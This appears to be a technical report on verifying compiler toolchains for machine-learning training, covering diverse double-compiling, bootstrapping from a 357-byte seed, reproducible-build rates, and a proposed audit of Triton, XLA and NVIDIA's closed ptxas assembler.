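In a master's thesis at the University of Oslo, *Improving Trust in Software through Diverse Double-Compiling and Reproducible Builds*, Skrimstad (2018) applied DDC to the main compiler for the Go language. He first wrote a backdoor that copied itself into new builds of the compiler and altered a simple "Hello, World!" program. He then built the same clean source, the test release Go 1.11beta1, from three starting compilers: an older official release (1.10.3), his infected copy of 1.11beta1, and GCC, which compiles Go with independently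 written code.

Go's normal build already compiles the compiler in stages, so he did not need to run the two compilations of DDC separately. He had to use the same working directory each time and leave two folders out of the comparison, one of cached files and one of leftovers from the first stage. The builds that started from Go 1.10.3 and GCC gave the same hash, beginning 5560, while the build that started from the infected compiler gave one beginning 03d9.

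When two compilers give different results, a third can help identify which one is corrupt. If several similarly trustworthy compilers give the same result and one differs, the one that differs is probably corrupt. Skrimstad warns that this is not certain, since the matching compilers may all carry the same backdoor and the different one may be the only clean one. In his experiment, two of the three starting compilers were versions of the official Go compiler, so the match between Go 1.10.3 and GCC matters most.

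His choice of language shows how few compilers were ready for the test at the time. He rejected Haskell because its main compiler did not give repeatable output. Rust had a second compiler that could build the main one, but each build took about half an hour on his machine. According to Malka and colleagues, a 2022 project called Camlboot later rebuilt the OCaml compiler from source and checked the result with diverse compilation.

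### What a match does and does not show

DDC compares the outputs of two compilers built from the same source code. It therefore does not require different compilers to produce identical binaries, which they almost never do for a program as large as a compiler. In the GCC demonstration, Wheeler compared the output of a GCC built by icc with the output of a GCC built by another GCC. The trusted compiler can produce code for a different type of processor, provided the auditor has a machine that can run stage1.

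A match also does not show that the source code is harmless. If s_A openly contains a backdoor, a faithful binary will contain it too, and the test will pass. A match lets the auditor rely on a review of the source code, but that review has to include s_P. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which an intruder adds a self-copying backdoor to the source code of one release and removes it from the next. Suppose release 2 has the backdoor in its source and is used to build release 3, whose source is clean. The binary of release 3 will still contain a backdoor. If an auditor runs DDC with release 2 as the parent and never reads release 2's source code, the binaries will match. Wheeler recommends repeating the test with a separate trusted compiler for every release, or at least at unpredictable intervals.

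The second compiler can be slow, lack most features, contain bugs and even carry backdoors, as long as it translates one program, s_P, correctly. An auditor could write a simple compiler for this purpose alone. That compiler may be too slow or too limited to replace the suspect one in daily work. If it did replace the suspect one, it would also become the new target, and an attacker would have to corrupt only that compiler. With DDC, the attacker has to corrupt both compilers in ways that give exactly the same result.

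Two compilers might share a fault by chance, even if they were written separately. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in an experiment that programmers who worked separately from the same specification tended to make mistakes on the same inputs. Wheeler replies that those programs had to handle a million test inputs, while DDC depends on a single pair, s_P and s_A. A self-copying backdoor also takes deliberate and skilful work, so two teams will not write the same one by accident. These points are a good answer to the worry about accidental faults, but they are less reassuring if the two compilers have a common supplier or author, as they might if the same AI model wrote both.

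A deliberate attacker has to guess which compiler the auditor will choose and corrupt it beforehand. Wheeler suggests several ways to make this harder:

- use a compiler from before the suspect one existed, taken from original disks that nobody could have altered since
- run the test on a different operating system and type of processor
- rename and rearrange parts of the source code before the first compilation, so that a trigger no longer recognises it
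- repeat the test with several trusted compilers, or write one and keep it secret

Wheeler compares the resulting evidence to proof in a court of law rather than in mathematics. The comparison is fair because, although the theorem is exact, the claim that c_T is independent of c_A rests on what the auditor knows about their makers. For icc, Wheeler pointed out that Intel was a separate organisation and unlikely to have copied GCC's code, because that would have broken GCC's licence. These are sensible reasons, but they would not rule out an attack by a government with access to both compilers.

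### Would DDC have caught the tampered strip?

Malka and colleagues, who spread a backdoor through NixOS with a tampered copy of the strip utility, argue that DDC would have missed it. In their view, the test replaces the compiler but not strip, so the tampered copy processes the binaries on both sides of the comparison and "cancels out". One reply is that Wheeler's method can vary the whole environment, including strip.

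Wheeler's text supports the reply. He recommends using a completely different environment to defeat backdoors in programs other than the compiler. By "environment" he means everything that supports the compiler, from the processor to the operating system and its libraries. He also writes that an auditor who distrusts the assembler, the linker or any other component can count it as part of c_A and add its source code to s_A. In the extreme case, c_A becomes all the software on the machine. Both suggestions appear in his first paper. His proof also assumes that no program used in the test interferes with the result. A test that runs the tampered strip breaks this assumption, so the proof does not apply to it.

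But Malka and colleagues are right about a test that changes only the compiler. In his GCC demonstration, Wheeler treated the assembler and linker as outside programs and trusted them. An auditor who did the same on NixOS and kept the system's `strip` program would compare two infected binaries and find that they matched.

Treating strip as DDC treats the compiler is better than simply substituting another version, which can arrange the same file differently and make an honest binary fail the test. The auditor would include strip's source code in the test, build it during the first stage on an independent system, and use that first copy, which can stay unstripped, to process the stage2 binaries. The new strip would differ in its bytes from the one in NixOS but do the same job, so clean originals should match and infected ones should not.

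The strip attack is therefore a reason to widen the test rather than a limit on the method. Widening it takes a lot of work, because the auditor needs the source code of every program included, a repeatable build of each, and independent tools for the first stage. Wheeler never went that far, and his dissertation lists recompiling a whole operating system as future work.

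## Can LLVM, Triton and XLA be rebuilt from a small trusted seed and double-compiled?

LLVM and Triton can probably be rebuilt from a small trusted seed and double-compiled, but XLA can only in part so far. Free-software developers have built the C compiler GCC from a seed of 357 bytes, and a recent GCC can compile LLVM. Packagers have built Triton from source with an LLVM they compiled themselves. XLA's build still depends on binaries built elsewhere. Nobody appears to have published a double-compiling test of Triton or XLA, though an auditor could run one on Triton with existing tools.

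### From 357 bytes to GCC

Guix developers spent years shrinking their distribution's 250 MiB bootstrap seed. In *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023), they announced a graph of more than 22,000 packages rooted in a 357-byte program called hex0.

hex0 reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, ignores comments, and writes each pair as one byte. One line of its own source consists of `58` and the comment `POP_EAX`, the name of the Intel instruction with that code. The binary contains exactly the bytes that this commented text lists, so Guix counts it as source code. Anyone can check the match with two standard Unix commands, one that deletes the comments and one that turns the digits into bytes. A patient reader could also do it by hand with a manual of Intel instructions.

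From there the chain climbs in small steps:

- hex0 builds hex1 and hex2, which let a programmer name a place in the program instead of working out its address.
- These lead to M0, an assembler, then to cc_x86, a compiler for a small part of C, and to M2-Planet, which handles more of the language. All the tools up to this point belong to stage0, a project by Jeremiah Orians.
- M2-Planet compiles GNU Mes, an interpreter for the language Scheme in about 5,000 lines of simple C. Mes runs MesCC, a C compiler written in Scheme.
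- MesCC compiles TinyCC (tcc), the small C compiler that Wheeler used in his first demonstration of DDC.
- TinyCC compiles GCC 2.95.3, along with old versions of the C library and binutils.
- Further steps lead to GCC 4.9.4, from which Guix goes on to build newer compilers.

The chain uses such old versions because newer ones are harder to start from. Building GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8, released in 2013, so the chain has to pass through an earlier GCC written in C. The GNU C library has needed Python since 2018, so anyone who wants a current Linux system has to build CPython early. In 2023 the chain worked only on x86 processors. The old GCC 2.95.3 does not support RISC-V, a newer processor design, so developers had to adapt later versions of GCC and TinyCC.

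### What lies beneath the seed

Besides the 357-byte hex0, Guix has to trust a prebuilt binary of Guile, another Scheme interpreter, which it uses to run the first builds. At about 25 MiB, this binary is more than 70,000 times the size of hex0. Guile also runs the Scheme versions of the shell and basic utilities that the early steps need. In 2023 Guix's developers were working on moving some of these jobs to Mes. By then a separate project, live-bootstrap, had built bash and make without Guile.

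The Linux kernel is also already running before hex0 starts. A tampered kernel could show an auditor the correct 357 bytes and execute different ones, or change a compiler while writing it to disk. The processor, its firmware and the disk could interfere in similar ways. An auditor can repeat the chain on machines with different kernels and processors and compare the results. This would expose tampering on one of the machines, but not tampering common to all of them.

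Even if the underlying machine is trustworthy, the chain only ensures that the binaries come from the source code. Somebody still has to read that source, and GCC and LLVM run to millions of lines.

### Camlboot: a small compiler that cleared a big one

Building a clean compiler from a seed does not by itself show whether the binaries people already use are clean. Camlboot, an OCaml project, built a compiler from a new seed and then used DDC to check the existing binaries.

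The OCaml compiler is self-hosting, and its developers distribute it with a compiled copy of itself for building the next one. In *Debootstrapping without Archeology*, Courant, Lepiller and Scherer (2022) describe how they built the compiler without that copy. They wrote an OCaml interpreter of about 3,000 lines in a small subset of OCaml, and a compiler for that subset in Scheme. With the interpreter, they could run the official compiler from source and have it compile itself.

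On one task, the interpreted compiler was 27,500 times slower than the normal one, so Courant and colleagues first used it to compile the interpreter, then ran the faster, compiled version. The full rebuild took less than four hours, compared with under two minutes for an ordinary build. The final design took about two person-months to write. When they recompiled the official source with the rebuilt compiler, the result matched the distributed binary of OCaml 4.07.1 bit for bit.

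The match is good evidence that this binary has no trusting-trust backdoor of its own. It is weaker evidence about the tools the experiment relied on, because it started from existing binaries of GCC and Guile. GCC compiled the program that runs OCaml's bytecode on both sides of the comparison, so a backdoor in GCC aimed at that program could have affected both. Repeating the test on Guix, with a GCC bootstrapped from hex0, would remove most of this weakness. The result also covers only one version of OCaml, and versions 4.08 and later are harder to rebuild because they use a parser generator that is itself written in OCaml.

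Courant and colleagues contrast writing a new compiler for the purpose, as they did, with what they call archaeology, in which developers revive old compilers and work forward version by version. Rust developers have combined the two approaches. A partial Rust compiler written in C++ builds version 1.39 of the official compiler, which builds 1.40, and so on, with each version taking about three hours. LLVM is written in C++, and writing a new compiler to build it would be far more work than writing Camlboot was, so the practical route is to build LLVM with GCC.

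### How far the chain reaches

According to Courant and colleagues, by early 2022 developers could build GCC 11 without starting from bootstrap binaries. GCC 11 is new enough to compile LLVM 21, and LLVM is the largest body of code that Triton and XLA share.

XLA also needs Java to build, because its build tool, Google's Bazel, is written mainly in Java. Most distributions build the Java development kit with a prebuilt copy they download. *Nix finally has a source-bootstrapped OpenJDK* (Zakaria, 2026) traces how Guix avoids this. An abandoned Java compiler written in C++ compiles an old Java library, and a small virtual machine written in C runs the result. After nineteen complete builds of the Java development kit, the chain reaches OpenJDK 25. The bootstrap takes 876 build steps. Nixpkgs, the package collection of NixOS, needs two because it starts from a 135 MB prebuilt kit.

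Nix users can now use the longer Guix chain as well. *GuixPkgs* (Zakaria, June 2026) presents a tool that translates Guix's build instructions into a form that Nix can run. Since both systems follow the same instructions, the Nix build is not independent of the Guix one.

Bazel itself remains a problem. Wurmus explained in *keras is broken* that Guix could not build Bazel because it needed many Java libraries that nobody had packaged. Bazel reached guix-science, a separate channel for scientific software, in October 2023. According to Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2023), a developer had been preparing a prebuilt Bazel to start from. *Building Bazel with Nix*, by the Nixpkgs packager layus, describes a basic conflict between the two tools. Bazel prefers precompiled dependencies and downloads its own, but Nix does not run such binaries unmodified. The same Guix developer found that to build jaxlib,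 the compiled part of JAX, he had to reconstruct by hand the dependencies that Bazel normally manages, including XLA and LLVM.

Nixpkgs builds XLA from source, with exceptions. Ainsworth, in *xla*, updated the build recipe to the XLA code of 21 February 2026. The recipe removes a step that would download prebuilt LLVM tools, but Bazel still downloads a prebuilt CPython and runs it during the build. Nix must modify that binary with patchelf, one of the utilities that could carry a self-copying backdoor. The recipe covers only XLA's CPU backend on x86 Linux, so it does not test the code that generates PTX. Nixpkgs also listed its source build of jaxlib as broken in December 2024.

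PyTorch is further along. Courtès merged a version built from source into Guix in 2024. Debian also builds PyTorch from source, and moved version 2.9 to LLVM 21 in January (Debian, 2026). PureOS's *libtorch2.6*, which is derived from Debian's package, is CPU-only, so it provides little evidence about a GPU build.

Triton is difficult mainly because each release requires a particular revision of LLVM, often one between two official versions, while distributions prefer to maintain a few shared versions. Nixpkgs has a recipe that supplies Triton 3.3.1 with its own LLVM and removes the downloads from the setup script, and also offers a prebuilt Triton 3.4.0. Debian's *triton* package was still at version 2.0.0 in May 2025, when 3.3.1 was current. It depended on LLVM 14, which helped keep it out of the next Debian release. But Debian had found this old version reproducible on four types of processor,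 which suggests that Triton's basic design does not prevent a repeatable build.

| Software | Where packagers build it from source | What still gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| CPython | Guix, Nixpkgs and Debian | some projects download a prebuilt copy anyway |
| LLVM and Clang | Guix, Nixpkgs and Debian | they need a modern C++ compiler |
| OpenJDK 25 | Guix, and Nix through GuixPkgs | Nixpkgs itself starts from a prebuilt kit |
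| Bazel | guix-science and Nixpkgs | prebuilt Java components or an existing Bazel |
| PyTorch | Guix and Debian | Debian's package does not cover GPUs |
| Triton | Nixpkgs, and an old version in Debian | each release needs its own LLVM revision |
| XLA | Nixpkgs, for CPUs only | Bazel, prebuilt CPython and a particular Clang |

### How many packages are reproducible?

Double-compiling needs repeatable builds, and most Linux packages now have them. In May, Levsen (2026) reported in *reproduce.debian.net* that independent rebuilds matched 97.2% of Debian's packages for x86-64 machines in forky, the next release, and 95.6% in trixie, the current one. On RISC-V the figure for forky was 91.6%. Debian now blocks new packages that are not reproducible, and packages that have stopped being reproducible, from entering its next release, but it allows exceptions on request (Debian, 2026).

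These rebuilds try to repeat the original conditions, including the versions of all the tools. Another Debian test, run by the Reproducible Builds project, changes the conditions on purpose. The project reports that 95.4% of forky's packages for x86-64 passed, 3.3% produced different binaries, and most of the rest failed to build. This test is closer to what DDC needs, because an auditor wants the two environments to have as little in common as possible.

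The largest study, *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025), rebuilt 709,816 packages from Nixpkgs snapshots taken between 2017 and 2023. More than 99% built successfully. The share that matched the original bit for bit rose over time, ranging from 69% to 91% apart from a temporary drop in 2020. In June 2020, a change in Python's package installer left only 6% of Python packages reproducible, but by April 2023 the figure was 98%. An auditor should repeat the check for every release, because an update to a single tool can break reproducibility.

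A high rate for a distribution does not guarantee anything about a particular compiler, and Triton or XLA could be among the few percent that fail. The rates also count independent rebuilds that start from the same prebuilt tools. *Lila* (2026), by contrast, is a system for collecting results from many separate builders, so that users need not rely on one organisation's report. <br>

### A procedure for Triton

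The experiment proposed below would test whether the open part of Triton's toolchain produces the PTX that its source code specifies.

1. Choose a Triton release and the exact LLVM revision it requires. Record hashes of all the source code, and stop the build from downloading anything else.
2. Double-compile Clang, the C++ compiler that could pass a backdoor on to LLVM and Triton. Use a GCC built by Guix from the 357-byte seed as the trusted compiler.
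3. Build Triton's LLVM, and then Triton, in two environments. One can be Guix, with its GCC. The other can be Debian on a different machine, with the Clang from step 2.
4. In both environments, compile the same set of kernels with the same settings, for the same type of GPU. The set should include the matrix multiplications and other kernels that the training run will use.
5. Compare the PTX files byte for byte. Then compile the same kernels with the official Triton wheel and compare that output too.

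In step 2, let *s* be the source of a Clang release, *g* the GCC from Guix, and *c_A* the Clang binary under test, which an earlier build of the same source produced. The auditor computes

stage1 = compile(*s*, *g*)

stage2 = compile(*s*, stage1)

and checks that stage2 = *c_A*. If an older Clang built *c_A*, the first line has to use the older version's source instead. The C++ library, linker and build options must also match. A project as large as LLVM will probably have surprises like the copied library that held up Wheeler's test of GCC. Debian's Clang is a convenient candidate because Debian records the versions of the tools behind each package.

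Step 3 needs two separate environments as well as two compilers, so that a tool like the tampered `strip` cannot affect both builds. Guix builds its own `strip` starting from the 357-byte seed, and Debian's `strip` has a different build history. The auditor can also leave both Triton builds unstripped.

Most people install the official wheel in step 5. If its PTX matches the output of the two independent builds, the prebuilt LLVM inside it did nothing unexpected to the tested kernels.

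### Why compare the PTX?

PTX is the last form of a kernel that open-source code produces, and an auditor who finds a difference in the PTX can read the affected instructions without decompiling them.

Comparing PTX also does not require identical Triton binaries. GCC and Clang will compile Triton's source into different binaries, but both should follow the same steps and so produce the same PTX for a given kernel. DDC's second compilation relies on the same reasoning, except that here Triton takes the place of stage1 and the kernel takes the place of the compiler's source.

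The comparison covers only the kernels in the set, so it could miss a backdoor in LLVM that activates only for one particular kernel or type of GPU. The procedure therefore also double-compiles Clang, because a match there applies to everything Clang compiles. To get the same assurance for Triton, an auditor can build it with the tested Clang in both environments and try to make the binaries match bit for bit. A match would cover every kernel, but any small difference between the two linkers or directories could prevent one.

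Comparing the two builds cannot expose a backdoor in anything they share. Both builds would reproduce a backdoor in the source code of Triton or LLVM. Kernels that call libdevice, NVIDIA's math library, will contain the same NVIDIA code on both sides. The auditor can read that code in the PTX, but ptxas still has to turn the PTX into machine code.

If the PTX does not match, the auditor can have Triton save the kernel at each stage of compilation and find the first stage that differs, which narrows down the cause. Some differences will have harmless causes. For example, C++ does not fix the order in which function arguments are evaluated, and GCC and Clang often choose different orders. If one line of LLVM's source creates two instructions as arguments to the same function, the two builds may produce those instructions in different orders. The auditor can correct the line, or rebuild with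 the same tested compiler on both sides and see whether the difference goes away.

The version of ptxas can also cause innocent differences in the PTX, even though ptxas runs after Triton has written it. Triton chooses the PTX version based on the ptxas version, so two environments with different versions of ptxas may produce different PTX. Setting the PTX version explicitly solves this. The Nixpkgs recipe for Triton 3.1 had to correct how the PTX version was calculated.

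### Obstacles to a repeatable result

Autotuning is the most obvious obstacle. A programmer might list three tile heights, three widths and two ways of sharing the work among threads, which gives 18 versions of a kernel. Triton times them and keeps the fastest, but the timings change with the temperature of the chip and whatever else is running, so two uncompromised machines can easily end up with different versions. Developers can turn autotuning off during the test and compile all 18, so the comparison covers whichever version is later used in training. For the training run itself, they should record and reuse the selected version, because a different one may round differently.

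JIT compilation makes it harder to know what to compare, because Triton adapts each kernel to its arguments. For example, it can produce different code if the size of a matrix is a multiple of 16. The auditor must record these details for every kernel in the set. Each test should also begin with an empty cache, or it might compare old files from an earlier installation. After a training run, however, the cache is useful evidence, because the auditor can check whether an independent Triton reproduces the PTX stored there. Developers could also compile all their kernels in advance, test them, and refuse to run any others.

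Timestamps and file paths cause trouble mainly in step 2, where whole binaries must match. Levsen lists timestamps first among the causes, then build paths. In the Nixpkgs study, 14.8% of the unreproducible packages contained a build date, the most common of the four causes that were detectable automatically. Together the four explained only about a fifth of the failures, so some will need investigation by hand. Many build tools accept a fixed date through the standard `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` setting, and the auditor can use the same directory names on both machines. Ainsworth's XLA recipe replaces the variable part of each path with a row of "a"s and deletes cached Python files that contain timestamps. PTX contains no build date, but Triton may add the Python file's path to it as debugging information, which the auditor can switch off.

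Parallel compilation can also change a build's output. LLVM has thousands of source files, and a build normally compiles many of them at once. The output can vary if a build script uses files in the order in which they finish. A binary may also record how many processor cores the machine had. In the Nixpkgs study, 2.2% of the unreproducible packages had copied such settings into their output. The auditor can set the same number of parallel jobs on both sides and, if the results still differ, repeat the build with only one. A single-job build of LLVM is slow, but it is needed only once per release.

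LLVM needs a modern C++ compiler, which is the obstacle with no quick remedy. Wheeler suggested that an auditor could write a simple compiler just for the test. That is realistic for a program written in plain C, but C++ is so large that few teams have ever written a full compiler for it. Intel's icc, which Wheeler used to test GCC, is no longer an option for current code, and its successor is based on LLVM. GCC is therefore the obvious choice for testing Clang. The two come from different projects with different code, and the Guix chain builds GCC without starting from an old GCC binary. But an auditor who wanted several independent C++ compilers, as Wheeler also recommended, would have trouble finding them.

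### How XLA differs

An auditor can use the same general procedure for XLA, but with more preparation. Ainsworth found that current XLA code fails to build with GCC and with newer versions of Clang such as 21, so GCC cannot serve directly as the second compiler. XLA needs Clang 18, so the auditor would use GCC to build Clang 18, double-compile that, and then build XLA with it in two environments. Bazel, Java and CPython would also have to be built from source, or at least come from different suppliers in each environment. Otherwise, the same prebuilt CPython could change the source code of both copies of XLA before Clang reads it.

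A successful test of Triton would not cover XLA, because XLA has its own copies of Triton's compiler and LLVM, usually at different revisions and with its own patches. The auditor has to test those copies as part of XLA.

The comparison also needs more stages, because XLA decides which operations to merge before it generates any kernels. The auditor should give both builds the same StableHLO, the form in which JAX passes a model to XLA, and compare the optimised HLO they produce. If the HLO differs, the two builds may have divided the work into different kernels, so there is little point in comparing their PTX. If it matches, the auditor can compare the PTX for each kernel that XLA generated.

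Autotuning has a larger effect, because it can determine whether a matrix multiplication produces PTX that the auditor can compare or only a call to cuBLAS. XLA can save its autotuning results to a file and reload them, so the auditor can make both copies use the same choices. The auditor then needs to record that file as a build input, along with the source code and settings.

When the recorded choice is cuBLAS, the two programs will match if they make the same call, but the auditor learns nothing from this about the kernel that NVIDIA compiled. An auditor can set XLA to generate its own matrix multiplications where it can, which will probably make the model slower but brings more of its arithmetic into the PTX comparison. The auditor has no source code to compile for any operation that still goes to a closed library.

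## What can be done about an assembler whose source code is secret?

Outsiders can't use diverse double-compiling to check ptxas, NVIDIA's assembler, because the test compares a binary with its source code and they have only the binary. NVIDIA could let an outside evaluator run the test, which would give the strongest evidence about ptxas itself. Without NVIDIA's help, a defender can study ptxas's machine code, replace ptxas with an open program, or move to chips whose whole compiler is open. Some open replacements are fast, but none yet officially supports Hopper or the data-centre version of Blackwell, which developers buy for large training runs.

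The test itself would be simple to set up. ptxas does not compile itself, so its parent is a C++ compiler. An outsider who decompiled version 13.0.88, grigoryevko, in *Methodology*, reports that the analysis software identified this compiler as GCC. Let *s_G* be the source code of that version of GCC, *s_X* the source code of ptxas, and *c_T* the trusted compiler. The auditor would compute

stage1 = compile(*s_G*, *c_T*)

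stage2 = compile(*s_X*, stage1)

and check whether stage2 matches the ptxas that NVIDIA ships. Anyone can do the first step, for instance with a GCC from Guix's 357-byte seed as the trusted compiler. The second step needs *s_X*, which NVIDIA keeps secret.

### Letting an evaluator see the source

NVIDIA could run the test on its own computers and publish the hash of the result. That would help customers who worry about an intruder in the company's build system, but not those who suspect NVIDIA itself or a government with influence over it.

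An outside evaluator could give better evidence by bringing a separate computer and a trusted compiler, building ptxas from NVIDIA's source, and publishing the hash if the result matched the released binary. Anyone with the same release could then check their own copy against that hash in a second, without seeing the source code.

NVIDIA would first need a repeatable build. The ptxas binary contains a build-system path beginning `/dvs/p4/build`, so the evaluator would probably have to use the same directory names, as Wheeler did for GCC. The evaluator would also need the right versions of GCC and the linker, and every build setting. Somebody would still have to read the source, which compiles to about 26 MB of machine code. Each new release would need its own test, as would the other copies of the translator in nvlink, the driver and the library that NVIDIA supplies to applications that compile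 PTX themselves.

Microsoft set a partial precedent when it launched a Government Security Program that let governments review Windows source code free of charge (Microsoft, 2003). A Russian organisation joined with the authority of the country's government communications agency, so a company can show valuable code even to a state that its home government distrusts. The program now includes over 40 countries and international organisations, represented by more than 100 agencies (Microsoft, *Government Security Program*). Officials can search the code with their own tools at a centre in Singapore, according to a report from its opening (Siew, 2016, *Microsoft opens up source code, offers cyber security expertise to governments*).

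However, Microsoft set up this access for finding weaknesses in Windows, and it does not let a government check a binary. Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code* (2003) reports that the original terms did not allow participants to alter or recompile the code. Microsoft's *Online Access to Source Code* describes the online service as read-only. Under such terms, a government can study the source but cannot confirm that it produced the copy of Windows on its computers, so it could miss a trusting-trust attack, which is present in the binary but not in the source.

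A reading room for ptxas would have the same weakness, so NVIDIA would have to allow at least one supervised build. It could protect its secrets by keeping the evaluator's computer afterwards and releasing only the hash.

### Mesa's NAK compiler

NAK is the most developed open-source program that writes SASS. It is part of Mesa, a collection of open-source graphics drivers. Mesa's NVK driver uses it to support Vulkan, a standard interface for graphics and computing, on NVIDIA GPUs. Like ptxas, NAK chooses registers, orders the instructions and encodes them, but its input is NIR, the intermediate representation that Mesa's drivers share, rather than PTX.

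Faith Ekstrand, who leads the work on NVK, wrote a first draft of the NAK compiler in about six months. According to Ekstrand's *nouveau,nvk*, the draft could compile compute kernels for Turing GPUs, but many things failed unless the user forced instructions to run one at a time. NAK joined Mesa soon afterwards in 425 changes, according to Phoronix's *Rust-Written NAK Compiler Merged For Nouveau/NVK In Mesa 24.0*, and became the default for Turing and newer chips. A small group has been improving the compiler since the first draft.

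An early 2026 edition of Mesa's *NVK* lists support for every generation from Kepler (the GeForce 600 series) to Ada, and for consumer Blackwell cards, but not for Hopper. In *Mesa 25.2 brings new hardware support for Nouveau users*, Ekstrand (2025) explained that the developers had mostly enabled Hopper in theory, but that most of them had no Hopper GPU to test it on.

The developers had similar trouble with consumer Blackwell, which brought the biggest change to NVIDIA's instruction set since Turing. Ekstrand said in a conference talk, *Nouveau/NVK Update* (2025), that one of the four main contributors never got a card and worked from the disassembler instead. An older edition of Mesa's *NVK* warns that support for a new generation may take up to a year after launch, because the developers have to wait for hardware and for NVIDIA's documentation. A government could easily buy the hardware,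 but it would find it harder to make NVIDIA publish documentation sooner.

Mesa 25.2 added support for tensor cores on Turing and later chips (Mesa, 2025). That September, *Cooperative Matrix in NVK* (Herbst, 2025) listed the supported number formats as int8, fp16 and fp32. The list omits bfloat16, the usual format for training large models, and covers only the older kind of tensor-core instruction, in which 32 threads cooperate, while Hopper's fastest instructions use 128.

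The latest speed figures come from the same talk. On a small matrix-multiplication benchmark, NVK began at 20% of the speed of NVIDIA's own driver. It had reached 70% in Mesa's main version and up to 92% on a development branch. Much of the gain came from correcting mistakes. For example, a wrong memory setting had limited the GPU to one group of threads where two would fit, and fixing it doubled the speed. If matrix multiplication limited the speed of a training run that took 90 days with NVIDIA's driver, the run would take about 98 days at 92% of the speed and about 129 days at 70%.

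These percentages make NAK look somewhat better than it is, because they compare it with NVIDIA's Vulkan driver and almost everyone trains with CUDA. In July 2025, airlied (2025), in *ramalama/mesa*, ran an 8-billion-weight language model on several systems and found that even NVIDIA's Vulkan driver was slower than CUDA. NVK was "a fair way behind", though Mesa had only just added its basic tensor-core support. A year later, Phoronix's *NVK Vulkan Performance Improving With Mesa 26.2 Against NVIDIA Proprietary Driver* reported that NVK was still improving with each release.

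Compatibility is a bigger obstacle than speed for Triton and XLA. Both produce PTX, and *Open-Source NVIDIA NVK Vulkan Driver Now Supports DLSS* (Larabel, 2026) reports that Mesa cannot translate PTX into NIR. Somebody would have to write that translator or make Triton generate NIR directly.

The small machine-learning framework tinygrad can already turn its kernels into NIR and compile them with NAK, without using PTX or ptxas. tinygrad's *Runtimes* lists Ampere and Ada GPUs for the framework's NVIDIA runtime. It is unclear how fast tinygrad is with NAK, and developers would have to rewrite PyTorch or JAX training code to use it.

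### How independent is NAK?

NAK's developers still rely on NVIDIA for some information. Mesa's *External Hardware Documentation and Resources* explains that they test NAK's instruction encodings against nvdisasm, NVIDIA's closed-source disassembler. Red Hat also holds confidential NVIDIA documents on instruction latency, the number of cycles an instruction takes to finish.

The disassembler poses little danger. Tampering with it would probably cause a test to fail, and the developers also run instructions on real GPUs and check the answers.

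The latencies matter more because NVIDIA's chips rely on the compiler to make many instructions wait until their inputs are ready. A latency that is one cycle too low could let a kernel use an old value, which would be a subtle way to sabotage an open compiler without touching its code. But the numbers are visible in NAK's source, and anyone with a GPU can measure them.

Because NAK is open source, an auditor could extend the previous section's test of Triton down to machine code by also building NAK in both environments and comparing the SASS. NAK is written in Rust, so the auditor would also need the slow, version-by-version rebuild of the Rust compiler.

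### GASS, hand assemblers and Booth

GASS, a research compiler from Hong Kong, fits the machine-learning toolchain better than NAK. *An LLVM-based Open-Source Compiler for NVIDIA GPUs* (Yan, Wang and Chu, 2022) describes it as an extension of LLVM. GASS takes LLVM IR, which Triton and XLA already produce, and writes a finished cubin, so it replaces both LLVM's NVPTX backend and ptxas. It supports Volta, Turing and Ampere in about 14,000 lines of code. Yan and colleagues measured instruction latencies on GPUs, without confidential documents.

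They tested GASS on matrix multiplications that Triton had generated for the tensor cores of a V100, a Volta data-centre GPU. The multiplications used 16-bit inputs and 32-bit sums, as is common in training. Across matrix sizes up to about 10,000 and two tile sizes, kernels from GASS averaged 1.03 times the speed of kernels from ptxas 11.4. The largest gain, 23%, came from converting short branches into instructions that each thread either carries out or skips.

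This is the best evidence that a small team can match ptxas on the operation that matters most in training. But it covers one operation on one chip, and both the chip and the ptxas version are now old. GASS also builds on LLVM 12, so using it with current Triton would require porting it to a much newer LLVM and adding support for Hopper and Blackwell.

Hobbyists and researchers have also written simpler tools. Mesa's list includes asfermi for the Fermi generation and maxas for Maxwell, both from before NVIDIA introduced tensor cores. These are assemblers in the narrow sense that they encode SASS instructions written by a programmer, and neither can do the optimising that ptxas does. But an expert could use this approach to write a few important kernels by hand, and a reviewer could check each line against its encoding. Kuter Dinel has worked out the instruction encodings for Ada and Hopper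 with a program that generates them automatically, which would save time for anyone writing a new assembler.

Booth, a hobby project from New Zealand, compiles CUDA C and Triton without using LLVM. According to Zaneham's *Booth*, it stops at PTX on NVIDIA hardware, so an auditor can use it to check Triton and LLVM but still has to rely on ptxas. Booth needs only a C99 compiler to build, which is a great advantage for an auditor because C99 is a much smaller language than the C++ that LLVM requires, and the auditor could more realistically write a compiler for it. Booth can also compile a Triton kernel for an ordinary x86 processor, which would let the auditor compute the same result without a GPU.

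| Program | What it takes and produces | NVIDIA generations | Tensor cores | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAK | NIR to SASS | Kepler to Ada, consumer Blackwell; Hopper untested | Turing and later | 70% to 92% of NVIDIA's Vulkan driver on matrix multiplication (2025) |
| tinygrad with NAK | Python to NIR to SASS | Ampere and Ada | unclear | unclear |
| GASS | LLVM IR to SASS | Volta, Turing and Ampere | yes, tested on Volta | 103% of ptxas 11.4 on matrix multiplication (2022) |
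| maxas | handwritten SASS to machine code | Maxwell | none on these chips | depends on the programmer |
| asfermi | handwritten SASS to machine code | Fermi | none on these chips | depends on the programmer |
| Booth | CUDA C, HIP or Triton to PTX | depends on ptxas | unclear | depends on ptxas |

A replacement assembler protects only the kernels it assembles. Developers would also have to avoid cuBLAS and stop the driver from compiling PTX itself. If they adopted NVIDIA's newer Tile IR, they would need a substitute for tileiras as well.

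### Reading 40,185 functions

An auditor could instead look for a backdoor in the ptxas binary. The decompilation makes this much easier, because grigoryevko's software recovered readable code for 39,881 of the binary's 40,185 functions. The reference also explains how to make ptxas print its internal form of a kernel at chosen points, so an auditor can see where an instruction changed, as long as the printed form is accurate.

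Only about 200 of the functions are individually identified. grigoryevko rates around 30 of these as certain, 130 as more than 90% likely and 40 as 70% to 90% likely. The other 39,985 are unidentified, or placed only in a broad part of the program. About 4,000 of them encode instructions and follow one template, so an auditor could write a program to look for any that deviate. At an hour each, the rest would take one person about 18 years. Many are very short and would take less time, but the largest exceed 200 KB.

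Each new release moves the functions to new addresses, but most of the algorithms stay the same, so a second audit should take less work than the first.

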